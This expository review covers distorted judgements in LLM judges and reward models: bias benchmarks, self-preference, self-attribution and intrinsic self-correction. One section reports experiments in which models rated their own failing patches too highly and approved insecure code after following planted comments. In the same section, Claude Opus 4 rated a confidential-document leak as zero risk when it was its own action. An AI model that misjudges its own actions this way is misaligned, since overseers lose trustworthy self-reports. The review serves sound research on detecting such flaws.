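# Training learned systems to revise distorted evaluative judgements

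## What is a distorted evaluative judgement in a learned system?

A learned system gets its behaviour from data rather than hand-written rules. The main example today is the large language model (LLM), a network that first learns to continue text and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such systems routinely judge which of two answers is better, how risky a command would be, or whether a piece of work is finished. An *evaluative judgement*, or appraisal, is any verdict, score, rating or choice that treats something as better or worse, safer or riskier, or a success or a failure. It is *distorted*, or biased, when something irrelevant to the thing judged shifts it in a consistent direction, as when an answer gets a higher mark just for being long.

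Developers use models to grade other models because human grading is slow and expensive, and they often train the graded models on the results. A graded model can then learn the grader's distortions. Researchers have tried to prevent distortions, to get models to notice and correct them afterwards, and to detect them from outside when a model's explanation of its verdict omits them.

### The forms an evaluation takes

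A *judge model* is an LLM that compares or scores answers, usually in words. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told their judges to compare two responses on six criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore the responses' order and length. Each LLM judge wrote a short explanation ending in a verdict. The study also covered typed decision models, mostly LLMs fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer and no text.

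A *reward model* gives a single answer a single number. Developers train it on human preferences and then use its scores to train other models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out the usual link between scores and preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(I, R) is the score of response R to instruction I, then

P(R₁ preferred to R₂) = σ(r(I, R₁) − r(I, R₂)),

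where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only the difference counts, so a reward model that adds a little to every answer with bullet points tilts every comparison between a list and plain prose.

Models also assess their own work, as when a coding agent writes a patch and then judges whether it is safe to merge. The irrelevant factor in these judgements can be authorship. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studied ten frontier models and found that a model often rated the same action better when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

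The last form involves choices rather than ratings. Researchers offer a model many pairs of outcomes, record which it picks, and fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that higher numbers predict the picks. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models' choices contain fewer cycles (A over B, B over C, yet C over A) and that a utility function fits them better. This is evidence that the choices are orderly, but they could still be distorted, since a model that always favoured the longer option would be perfectly orderly too. Choices alone also give researchers no explanation to inspect.

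### The formal definition

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give a definition that covers judge models and reward models alike. A judge J receives an instruction I, one or more responses R, and a context C, meaning whatever surrounds the responses in the prompt. Write Q(I, R) for the qualities of the responses that bear on the task. An ideal judgement depends on those and nothing else:

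J(I, R, C) = f(Q(I, R)).

Real responses also have attributes Z that are beside the point, such as tone, length or formatting, and the context may contain cues of its own, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. The judgement that comes out is then

J(I, R, C) = f(Q(I, R), Z, C).

The judge is distorted when changes in Z or C produce systematic changes in the verdict while Q stays fixed.

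What belongs in Z depends on the criterion. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that rewriting a claim in a plainer register is irrelevant if the judge is checking how well the claim fits its evidence, but relevant if the judge is rating tone. The size of an edit does not indicate its relevance, since changing a word or two (such as "some" to "all") can alter the correct verdict and rewriting a paragraph can leave it unchanged.

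"Systematic" excludes random error. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2012) likewise reserves the word "bias" in human judgement for deviations from a standard that are not just random error. LLM judges have plenty of random error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges that sampled their text at a standard level of randomness agreed with themselves on about 86% of repeated trials. Taking the majority verdict over repeated trials removes much of this error, but it does not remove a preference for whichever answer comes first. Similarly, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that adding tasks to a test set shrinks the random part of a measured difference between two systems but does not remove a systematic error by the judge.

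Lukassen and colleagues separate the effect of an irrelevant cue from a judge's ordinary inconsistency. They send the same prompt twice and record how often the verdict repeats (the consistency rate, CR). Then they add the cue and record how often the original verdict stays the same (the robustness rate, RR). The excess, E = CR − RR, is the additional share of verdicts that change when the cue is present. A judge that repeats 98% of its verdicts but keeps 80% of them under the cue has an excess of 18 percentage points.

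### Distortion and plain error

A judge can also misjudge Q itself because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to tell how good a response is. Zhou and colleagues call this *judgement error*, and it involves neither Z nor C.

In one of their examples, a judge compares a response that correctly says 0.9 is larger than 0.11 with one that says 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Suppose the judge picks the correct response at first. The experimenter then changes only the wrong response, so that it reads "According to the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4), 0.11 is greater than 0.9", and the judge switches to it. The response is just as false as before, so Q is unchanged. The judge switched because the fake citation changed Z.

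Another judge might pick the wrong response in both versions because it reads the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, and 11 is more than 9. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a case from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which no citation was involved. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, the model reasoned that 11 is greater than 8 and answered 9.11.

The two judges need different help. The judge that was swayed by the citation had made the comparison correctly a moment earlier, so it needs to give the citation less weight, and having it compare the answers again with the citation removed might be enough. Asking a judge that can't compare decimals to be less biased doesn't help. It needs the rule about decimal places, a calculator, or the correct answer. This difference matters for self-correction, because a model that re-examines its verdict without new information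 can at best use knowledge it already has.

Regularity alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that decimal mistakes are also systematic, and that one cause is how a model's input stage splits text, with 9.11 becoming "9", "." and "11". Such a mistake can recur every time and still count as an error, because it comes from misreading the digits the question is about.

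Distortion can be hard to tell from ignorance in practice. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The model was wrong in all 1,000 runs when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and right in all 1,000 when it used a plainer format ending in "Answer:". The layout has nothing to do with decimals but changed the answer, so this is distortion by the definition above, though anyone who had tried only the failing format would have put it down to ignorance. The result is narrow because it comes from a single-author preprint on one model, and only two of the five number pairs showed the failure. Sampling randomness was also set to zero, so the thousand runs are close to one run repeated. Still, the result is a good reason to vary the irrelevant features of a prompt before concluding that a model doesn't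 know something.

Researchers also disagree about whether particular cases count as bias. CALM, a widely used benchmark of judge biases, counts it as a bias when a judge overlooks broken reasoning behind a correct final answer. Zhou and colleagues object that this is an error rather than a bias, because the judge has simply failed to notice a fault. Their reading seems better, and the scoring supports it. Lukassen and colleagues kept this test but had to reverse their measure for it, because changing the verdict is the right response to broken reasoning.

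Error and distortion also reinforce each other. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges that assess code, found that irrelevant cues usually had larger effects on hard items, which fits the idea that a judge relies on the cue when the evidence is weak. Similarly, across most of their tests of typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found that cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that the model had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. More knowledge should therefore protect against some distortion, but not all of it, since an emotional tone, or a citation attached to the better answer, flipped even confident verdicts.

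### Three standards for calling a judgement distorted

The definition requires Q to stay fixed, but nobody observes Q directly. Researchers instead use an answer key, an invariance test, or people's opinions.

An **answer key** works where a right answer exists, as in arithmetic, but it records only whether a verdict was right, not why. Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to one of two responses. The accuracy of the median typed decision model rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse response, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. These models were penalizing citations wherever they appeared, and a benchmark that put citations only on the worse responses would have made this distortion look like better judgement.

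Scoring against an answer key also doesn't distinguish ignorance from bias. To separate them, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, measures the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong once the biasing cue is added. Many judgements have no answer key. Baron notes that the right answer to a decision usually depends on the values of the person deciding.

**Invariance** needs no answer key. The tester runs a *counterfactual test*, changing something irrelevant, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the verdict stays the same. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gave an early formal statement of this idea for machine-learning models in general. Of the three standards, invariance follows the definition most closely, because the test changes Z or C and tries to keep Q fixed.

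A judge that returns the same verdict for every input passes such a test perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both how often the verdict stays the same under edits that should not matter (S) and how often it changes under edits that should (R). A judge whose verdict never changes has S = 1 and R = 0. The researchers tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits changed the correct verdict. At a setting where S was 0.945, R was only 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts.

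An invariance test also finds only the cues that somebody thought to try. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees against measured biases, but states that these can mislead if the measurements miss a larger bias. The edit may also change Q. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM's emotional rewrite of an answer may make it less clear, and that marking down an answer for a made-up citation may be sound judgement.

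**Agreement with human labels** can settle some of those doubts, because people can say whether a change made an answer better. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, they collected three human opinions on each of 100 pairs. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average.

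But people have surface preferences too. In a sample of the data behind the reward models in that study, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The reward models agreed with people on this feature more than on any other, but we can't tell from that agreement whether lists deserved the preference. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface form. On five public label sets, these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Guessing between two answers would match 50%, so the results near 67% are stronger evidence that surface form predicts the labels than those near 55%, which are weak. A judge could score well against such labels by sharing the annotators' preference for surface form.

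### How training gets into a judgement

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training a model on example answers, which it learns to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Preference optimisation* uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its direct form raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

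In a case from OpenAI, a distorted evaluation spread through such training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal gave answers with the creature words higher scores than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in samples without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found answers with the creature words in its supervised fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit.

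Researchers can look for a distortion in a model's *chain of thought* or in its *activations*. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, and it may omit what actually influenced the answer. Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes an input, which researchers can read and alter. Sandoval copied part of the activations from a run in the working format into a run in the failing one, and the model then compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly. The repair did not work on the other number pair that had failed.

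### Prevention, revision and suppression

A learned system may stop giving distorted verdicts for one of three reasons. In *prevention*, the distortion does not arise. In *revision*, it arises and the system corrects it. In *suppression*, it remains, but the system stops expressing it.

OpenAI used both prevention and suppression against its models' references to goblins. To prevent them, it retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI suppressed the references in Codex, its coding tool, by adding an instruction against goblins to the text that precedes every user's request. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back.

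In the fake citation example, prevention means that the judge reads the citation and picks 0.9 from the start. With revision, it first leans towards 0.11, then sets the citation aside, compares the decimals and changes its verdict. With suppression, the citation still biases the judge's evaluation, but the bias no longer shows. The judge may keep choosing 0.11 and give the answer's clarity as its reason, or it may have learned to output 0.9 whenever it sees a citation while its underlying score still favours the other response.

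All three can end in the same verdict, so a correct final answer doesn't show which one took place. Typed decision models have visible probabilities, which can reveal a cue's effect even when the verdict stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues tested citations, claimed majorities, swapped positions and emotional tone, and found that on 19 to 24% of prompts the median model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 0.10. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, but if a developer used that probability as a reward, the cue would still influence the next model.

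## How do the judgements of current models go wrong?

Most tests of judge bias cover a few cues, such as the length or order of the answers. JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, covers twelve and tests both judge models and reward models on them. It measures how models judge answers written by people and other models. A model that is to correct itself must also judge its own work, and the evidence on that is newer and more disputed.

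### Twelve biases in four groups

The benchmark sorts biases by whether the irrelevant cue is in the response, the surrounding prompt, the order of the responses, or a statement about the writer's identity.

| Group | Bias | What pulls the verdict | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length | A longer answer | 291 |
| | Authority | Citations or named authorities | 380 |
| | Beauty | Attractive formatting | 304 |
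| | Assertiveness | Confident wording | 351 |
| | Sycophancy | Agreeing with or flattering the user | 295 |
| | Sentiment | Emotional tone | 397 |
| | Concreteness | Specific figures and technical terms | 362 |
| Context | Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one answer | 500 |
| | Superficial reflection | A phrase that makes the later answer look like a second thought | 500 |
| Presentation | Position | Place in the order | 500 |
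| Diversity | Gender | A statement of the writer's gender | 327 |
| | Race | A statement of the writer's race | 297 |

To test for each bias, the researchers drew 500 pairs of answers, one better than the other, from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of answers that people had compared. They also needed a second version of each pair with a cue that favours the worse answer. Except in the length test, they left out pairs whose worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, so that length would not interfere with the other cues.

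For the seven superficial biases, a Gemini model rewrote both answers, adding the feature being tested to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. For the context biases, the researchers left the answers unchanged and inserted either a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or the words "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" after the better answer and before the worse one. The position test swapped the order of the answers. The gender and race tests put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer.

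Rewriting an answer can change its quality, so the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judge the rewritten pairs and the pairs with identity statements. They kept a pair only if Gemini still agreed with the original human preference, which left 4,504 pairs in all. This filter probably makes the benchmark too easy, because it removes pairs where the cue swayed Gemini as well as pairs where the edit changed which answer was better. The removed pairs will have included some of the most effective cues.

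The gender and race tests also lack a control for irrelevant text. They compare an answer that includes an identity statement with the same answer without one. A judge could mark down an explanation of decimals that opens with "I am a woman" simply because that sentence is irrelevant. A neutral sentence in the same place, such as "I am left-handed", would have shown how much of the effect comes from identity.

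### Why the benchmark counts only verdicts that were right at first

The benchmark's *bias sensitivity rate* (BSR) is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is added. The cue always favours the worse answer. A judge that already preferred that answer will usually still prefer it, so its verdict can't be used to tell whether ignorance or the cue was responsible. Choosing correctly without the cue is some evidence that a judge can tell the two answers apart, which makes a later switch harder to attribute to missing knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, judged 3,777 pairs correctly without the cue and got 384 of those wrong with it, a BSR of 10.2%.

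Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because judges don't always repeat their verdicts. The excess measure of Lukassen and colleagues subtracts this inconsistency, but the BSR does not. Zhou and colleagues instead count the switches in the opposite direction, from wrong to right. If the cue did nothing, inconsistency alone would produce switches in both directions.

All 18 judges date from 2025 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues call judge models *generative* and reward models *discriminative*.

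| Judge | Right before cue (%) | BSR (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generative, general-purpose** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 384 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 11.8 | 444 | 222 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 12.3 | 476 | 273 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4 | 12.4 | 437 | 340 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 22.2 | 766 | 303 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 26.9 | 886 | 416 |
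| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1 | 35.2 | 1,087 | 118 |
| **Generative, fine-tuned as judges** | | | | |
| Selene-1-Mini | 75.2 | 23.9 | 816 | 168 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4 | 31.6 | 763 | 279 |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6 | 38.5 | 1,149 | 201 |
| Prometheus-7B | 66.1 | 42.4 | 1,251 | 352 |
| **Discriminative** | | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.3 | 11.4 | 270 | 200 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 11.4 | 288 | 243 |
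| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.8 | 20.6 | 499 | 230 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.8 | 23.0 | 552 | 220 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 83.1 | 23.3 | 588 | 161 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 80.3 | 25.0 | 614 | 227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM | 79.3 | 26.6 | 639 | 182 |

The reward models took only nine of the twelve tests, because the position and context tests do not fit a model that scores one answer at a time. Their overall rates are therefore not strictly comparable with those of the generative judges.

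The last two columns show a smaller net effect for the best judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo switched from right to wrong about nine times as often as from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by 21.5 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. For one of the Skywork reward models, the imbalance was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). A rate of 10 or 11% therefore overstates how much the cues reduced these judges' overall accuracy. But the switches from wrong to right aren't a reliable measure of noise, because the filter kept rewritten pairs that a strong judge still got right, and some of those may have become easier.

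A judge with a low average can also be very susceptible to particular cues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 1.7% of its correct verdicts to concrete detail, but 22.1% to attractive formatting and 19.5% to a claimed majority. Length was the worst cue for o4-mini, at 30.5%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs does not protect a judge either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM and the Skywork model built on Llama were right equally often before the cues were added, but one had twice the BSR of the other.

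Zhou and colleagues credit the low rates of Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to their ability to reason at length before giving a verdict. The table only weakly supports this, because Kimi-K2-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, did about as well, and most of the judges with high rates are much smaller or older. Size and age also complicate the finding that fine-tuned judges do worse than general-purpose ones. Selene, a fine-tuned judge, had a slightly lower rate than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of similar size.

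Reward models' scores give finer evidence than their verdicts. Adding the cue reduced the better answer's average lead in all seven reward models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM, the lead fell from 2.64 to 1.44 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula lowers the probability of preferring the better answer from 93% to 81%.

The position test detects only a bias towards the first answer. The better answer comes first and then moves to second place, so a judge that favours the first answer loses correct verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 83.0% of these pairs right in the original order and lost 52.8% of those correct verdicts after the swap. Some judges favour the second answer instead. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) examined records from an earlier experiment in which models chose between two descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first-listed text 92% of the time in one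 set of comparisons, and GPT-3.5 picked the second-listed text 89% of the time in another. In the median set, order alone decided 40% of the items.

### Anchoring on an earlier score

*Anchoring* is a judge's tendency to shift its judgement towards a value it has already seen. If a prompt contains an earlier score of 9 out of 10, an anchored judge will score the answer closer to 9 than it would have without seeing that score. This matters whenever a model re-evaluates its own work, because its earlier verdict is usually still in the conversation. JudgeBiasBench does not test for anchoring. Its closest test, for bandwagon bias, shows the judge the preference of a supposed majority rather than an earlier numerical score.

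Anchoring on a score is easy to test for in principle, by showing a judge the same answer with a low earlier score, a high one and none. It is harder to separate anchoring from a judge's bias towards its own choices. *Self-Attribution Bias* includes multiple-choice experiments designed to do this, in which a model rated every option from 0 to 10, chose one, and rated them all again. If the rating rises for whichever option the prompt shows as already chosen, the cause is anchoring or something equally general. If it rises more for the option that the model itself picked, the model is favouring its own choice.

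The experiments used 1,200 questions with known answers and 1,000 invented questions that nobody could answer, so knowledge could not explain the ratings. The models raised their ratings of the option they had chosen. This suggests something beyond general anchoring, but the experiments tested the effect of an earlier choice and provide little evidence about how strongly an earlier number would affect the ratings.

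### Self-preference and the January 2026 confound

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers cannot measure this, because a strong model's answers may be better. Later studies therefore used an answer key or independent judges to find cases where the judge's own answer was worse, and a vote for that answer seemed to show bias.

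In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues offer another explanation for this apparent self-preference. They observe that the questions used as evidence for it are ones the judge failed to answer well. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and so may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. The earlier studies had counted that incompetence as self-preference.

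Their correction adds a control. Take a question x that the judge J got wrong, and a better reference answer from another model. Let s(x, A) be the probability that J votes for answer A over the reference. The researchers measure s with J's own wrong answer, measure it again with a wrong answer from a different model, and subtract:

Δ = s(x, own wrong answer) − s(x, another model's wrong answer).

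The question is equally hard in both terms, and the judge is equally weak at it, so Δ should be about zero if the judge is merely confused.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% probability of winning, which looks like severe bias by the older method. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, so the surplus for its own was 20.0 points. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6% and other models' about 36%, so its surplus was negative. Across 37,448 comparisons, with 16 models and nine datasets, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method exceeded the control set by other models' wrong answers. About half of the combinations of model and dataset still had a statistically significant surplus.

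The effect varied a good deal around the average. Larger models often kept more of it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had surpluses of 10 to 20 points in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but those figures rest on few cases because a strong model makes few mistakes (20 in mathematics, 45 in coding, 50 in general knowledge). The judges were also old by 2026 standards, mostly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

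One objection is that the two wrong answers may be wrong in different ways. A judge that has just made a mistake will find it plausible, but may notice a different mistake by another model. The surplus would then come from agreement with the answer's content. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that shared the judge's mistake, and the results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that the remaining surplus comes from a model recognising its own work, since a familiar style of writing could also produce it.

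The confound matters for self-correction as well as for measurement. If a model defends its wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, hiding who wrote the answer won't correct its error of judgement.

### Later measurements of self-preference

Three more studies from 2026 measure self-preference in other ways, and their results look contradictory until one compares what each holds fixed.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested much newer models. Eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer the researchers computed

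answer rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own model).

A positive value means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. The average was +1.22 places, out of a possible seven, and all eight models had positive values. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias (+2.94) and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest (+0.32). The average was nearly the same (+1.26) when the judges ranked without a list of criteria. The average bias was about half as large in simulated conversations between doctors and patients.

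Rank bias corrects for the quality of a model's answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus highest, so its rank bias was a moderate +0.97. The two Qwen models seldom won, but they still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

Whether a judge appears to favour its own answers also depends a good deal on whether it scores or ranks them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale of 0 to 5 but ranked them 2.22 places higher, which is possible because a judge can score every model harshly and still rank itself first.

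Ansari and colleagues only partly control for the January confound. They compare how different judges rank the same answer, whereas Roytburg and colleagues compare one judge's verdicts on different answers. If a model wrongly believes that a certain drug is the best treatment, it will recommend that drug and rank highly any answer that recommends it, including its own. Its rank bias would then be positive even if authorship played no part. Testing the model on other models' answers that make the same recommendation would separate the effect of authorship from that of the mistaken belief. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether a model or its seven critics came closer to the truth.

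*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers of about equal quality to measure how much judges favour their own. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer regardless of which answer it saw first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when both answers came from other models.

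Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of cases, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite bias, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of cases against a baseline of 42.2%.

These results depend on the two scoring models, whose scores correlated only moderately (0.66). If both models overrate Claude's style, for example, then Claude's answers were not equal to the others and its apparent modesty may be accurate judgement. To check the scores, Yang and colleagues had three human experts group hard cases by quality. The experts' grouping agreed with the automatic one on 79.8% of pairs. That is reasonable agreement for cases so close in quality, but the remaining errors could still consistently count against one model.

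Żatuchin is the one who detects no premium for a model's own text. He reanalysed a 2025 experiment in which five models had each written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five had then chosen between a model's description and a human's. For each combination of writer i and chooser j he took the share y of choices that went to the model's text, and fitted

y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + error.

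Here aᵢ is how attractive writer i's text is to everyone, bⱼ is how far chooser j leans towards model-written text in general, and γ is the extra preference a model has for its own text. The estimate of γ was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models' shared preference for model-written text was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

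The study would very probably have detected a 5-point premium (97% power) but could easily have missed a 3-point one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he declares that the question bears on its business. However, the data are public, so anyone can recompute his figures.

These findings are compatible. Models share a preference for model-written text, which is a bias against human writers but isn't evidence of self-preference. Some judges also rank their own answers higher than other judges rank them, by an amount that varies greatly between models. The results of all four studies could occur without a judge knowing that an answer is its own. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the writers' names on 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A model probably ranks its answers highly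 because they fit the standards and beliefs it used to write them.

### Self-attribution: the same action in a different place

Self-preference concerns comparisons between answers by different writers. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate a single action, such as a program patch or an email, more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

*Self-Attribution Bias* compares three formats, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the *baseline* format, the user starts a new conversation, presents the action in a message and asks for a rating. In the *previous-turn* format, the action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the *same-turn* format, the model writes the action and rates it within one reply. The researchers separately varied whether the model being tested had produced the action itself,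 or whether they had taken it from another source and presented it as the model's own.

The main coding test used issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with automated tests, that a weaker model had failed to solve. A model wrote a patch, the tests determined whether it worked, and the model rated the patch's correctness.

The study uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so raising every rating by the same amount would leave it unchanged.

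At baseline the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, which means they put a random pair of one working and one failing patch in the wrong order about 1 time in 100. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 errors in 100) when the patch was in an earlier turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when the model rated the patch in the same reply that contained it. It fell because the models raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, which is a serious problem for a model meant to catch its own mistakes. These figures come from one comparison and are not an average over the ten models, and the paper's text and figure caption name different models as the rater.

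Judgements of risk shifted in the same direction. The researchers planted comments in program files that looked like notes from the maintainers and encouraged insecure code. They kept the patches in which a model had followed these comments, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. In a simulated office where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals from low to high risk also occurred, but 5 to 10 times less often.

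The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. In the code tests, other models' patches usually caused little or no inflation when they were placed in the same position in the conversation. In the main coding comparison, the AUROC with another model's patches stayed at 0.99 in all formats. A developer who tests a self-monitoring system on a fixed set of examples could therefore conclude that it works, and then find that it does worse on its own actions.

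Some models, however, also underrated risk in prepared computer-use scenarios that they had not produced. With prepared essays on ethical questions, the average shift was mixed, and seven of the ten models rated the essays as *more* harmful when the conversation presented them as the model's own. The evidence that models have a general bias towards themselves is therefore much stronger for actions they have taken than for text that researchers have attributed to them.

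**Telling a model who wrote the work has little effect on its judgement.** The researchers varied the baseline prompt so that it said the model had written an insecure patch, said another model had, or didn't mention the writer. The average ratings mostly stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, while moving the model's own patch into its earlier turn lowered the risk rating by much more. The medical study likewise found that revealing names had a small effect. However, Żatuchin's review of the field cites a 2026 study by Chae and colleagues in which a bare "self" label did shift scores. Even so, telling a model to "judge this as if someone else wrote it" seems unlikely to do much if the work remains in the model's own turn.

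**Longer reasoning does not reliably help either.** The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different allowances for hidden reasoning before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. Where the bias did weaken with more reasoning, they suggest that the long stretch of reasoning put some distance between the model and its action. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step reduced the controlled measure of self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for the Qwen models. Both results come from older models, and the test of reasoning allowances covers only one model. Still, they suggest that reasoning can't be relied on to correct the bias when a judge evaluates its own answer, even if it helps when the judge compares answers written by others.

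Nobody has explained how self-attribution bias arises inside the network. The study compares it with the human tendency to stand by a decision once made, but this analogy doesn't explain the mechanism. The study's tasks were short, usually a single action followed by a rating, and an agent that works for hours may behave differently.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by copying the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. Asking a follow-up question in the original conversation is still tempting because it is simpler to build and takes less computation, since the system can reuse its earlier processing.

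## Can a model correct a judgement when asked to look again?

The simplest way to correct a model's judgement is to ask the model to check it. In the usual procedure, the model gives a verdict in response to one prompt, criticises it in response to a second, and makes a final decision in response to a third, which includes the criticism. It gets no training for this and no new facts, tools or outside opinions. Huang, Chen and colleagues called this *intrinsic self-correction* in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023).

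### Early results

*Self-Refine* (2023) established the basic method, in which a single model writes an answer, comments on it and uses the comments to rewrite it, repeating the cycle until it meets a stopping condition. The published examples include a dull chat reply made more engaging and a program made more efficient.

Huang and colleagues tested the same idea on reasoning problems. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right, so revision could never spoil a correct answer. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the score fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two, and GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one round lowered GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%,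 perhaps because the request for a review pushed the model towards one of the other plausible options.

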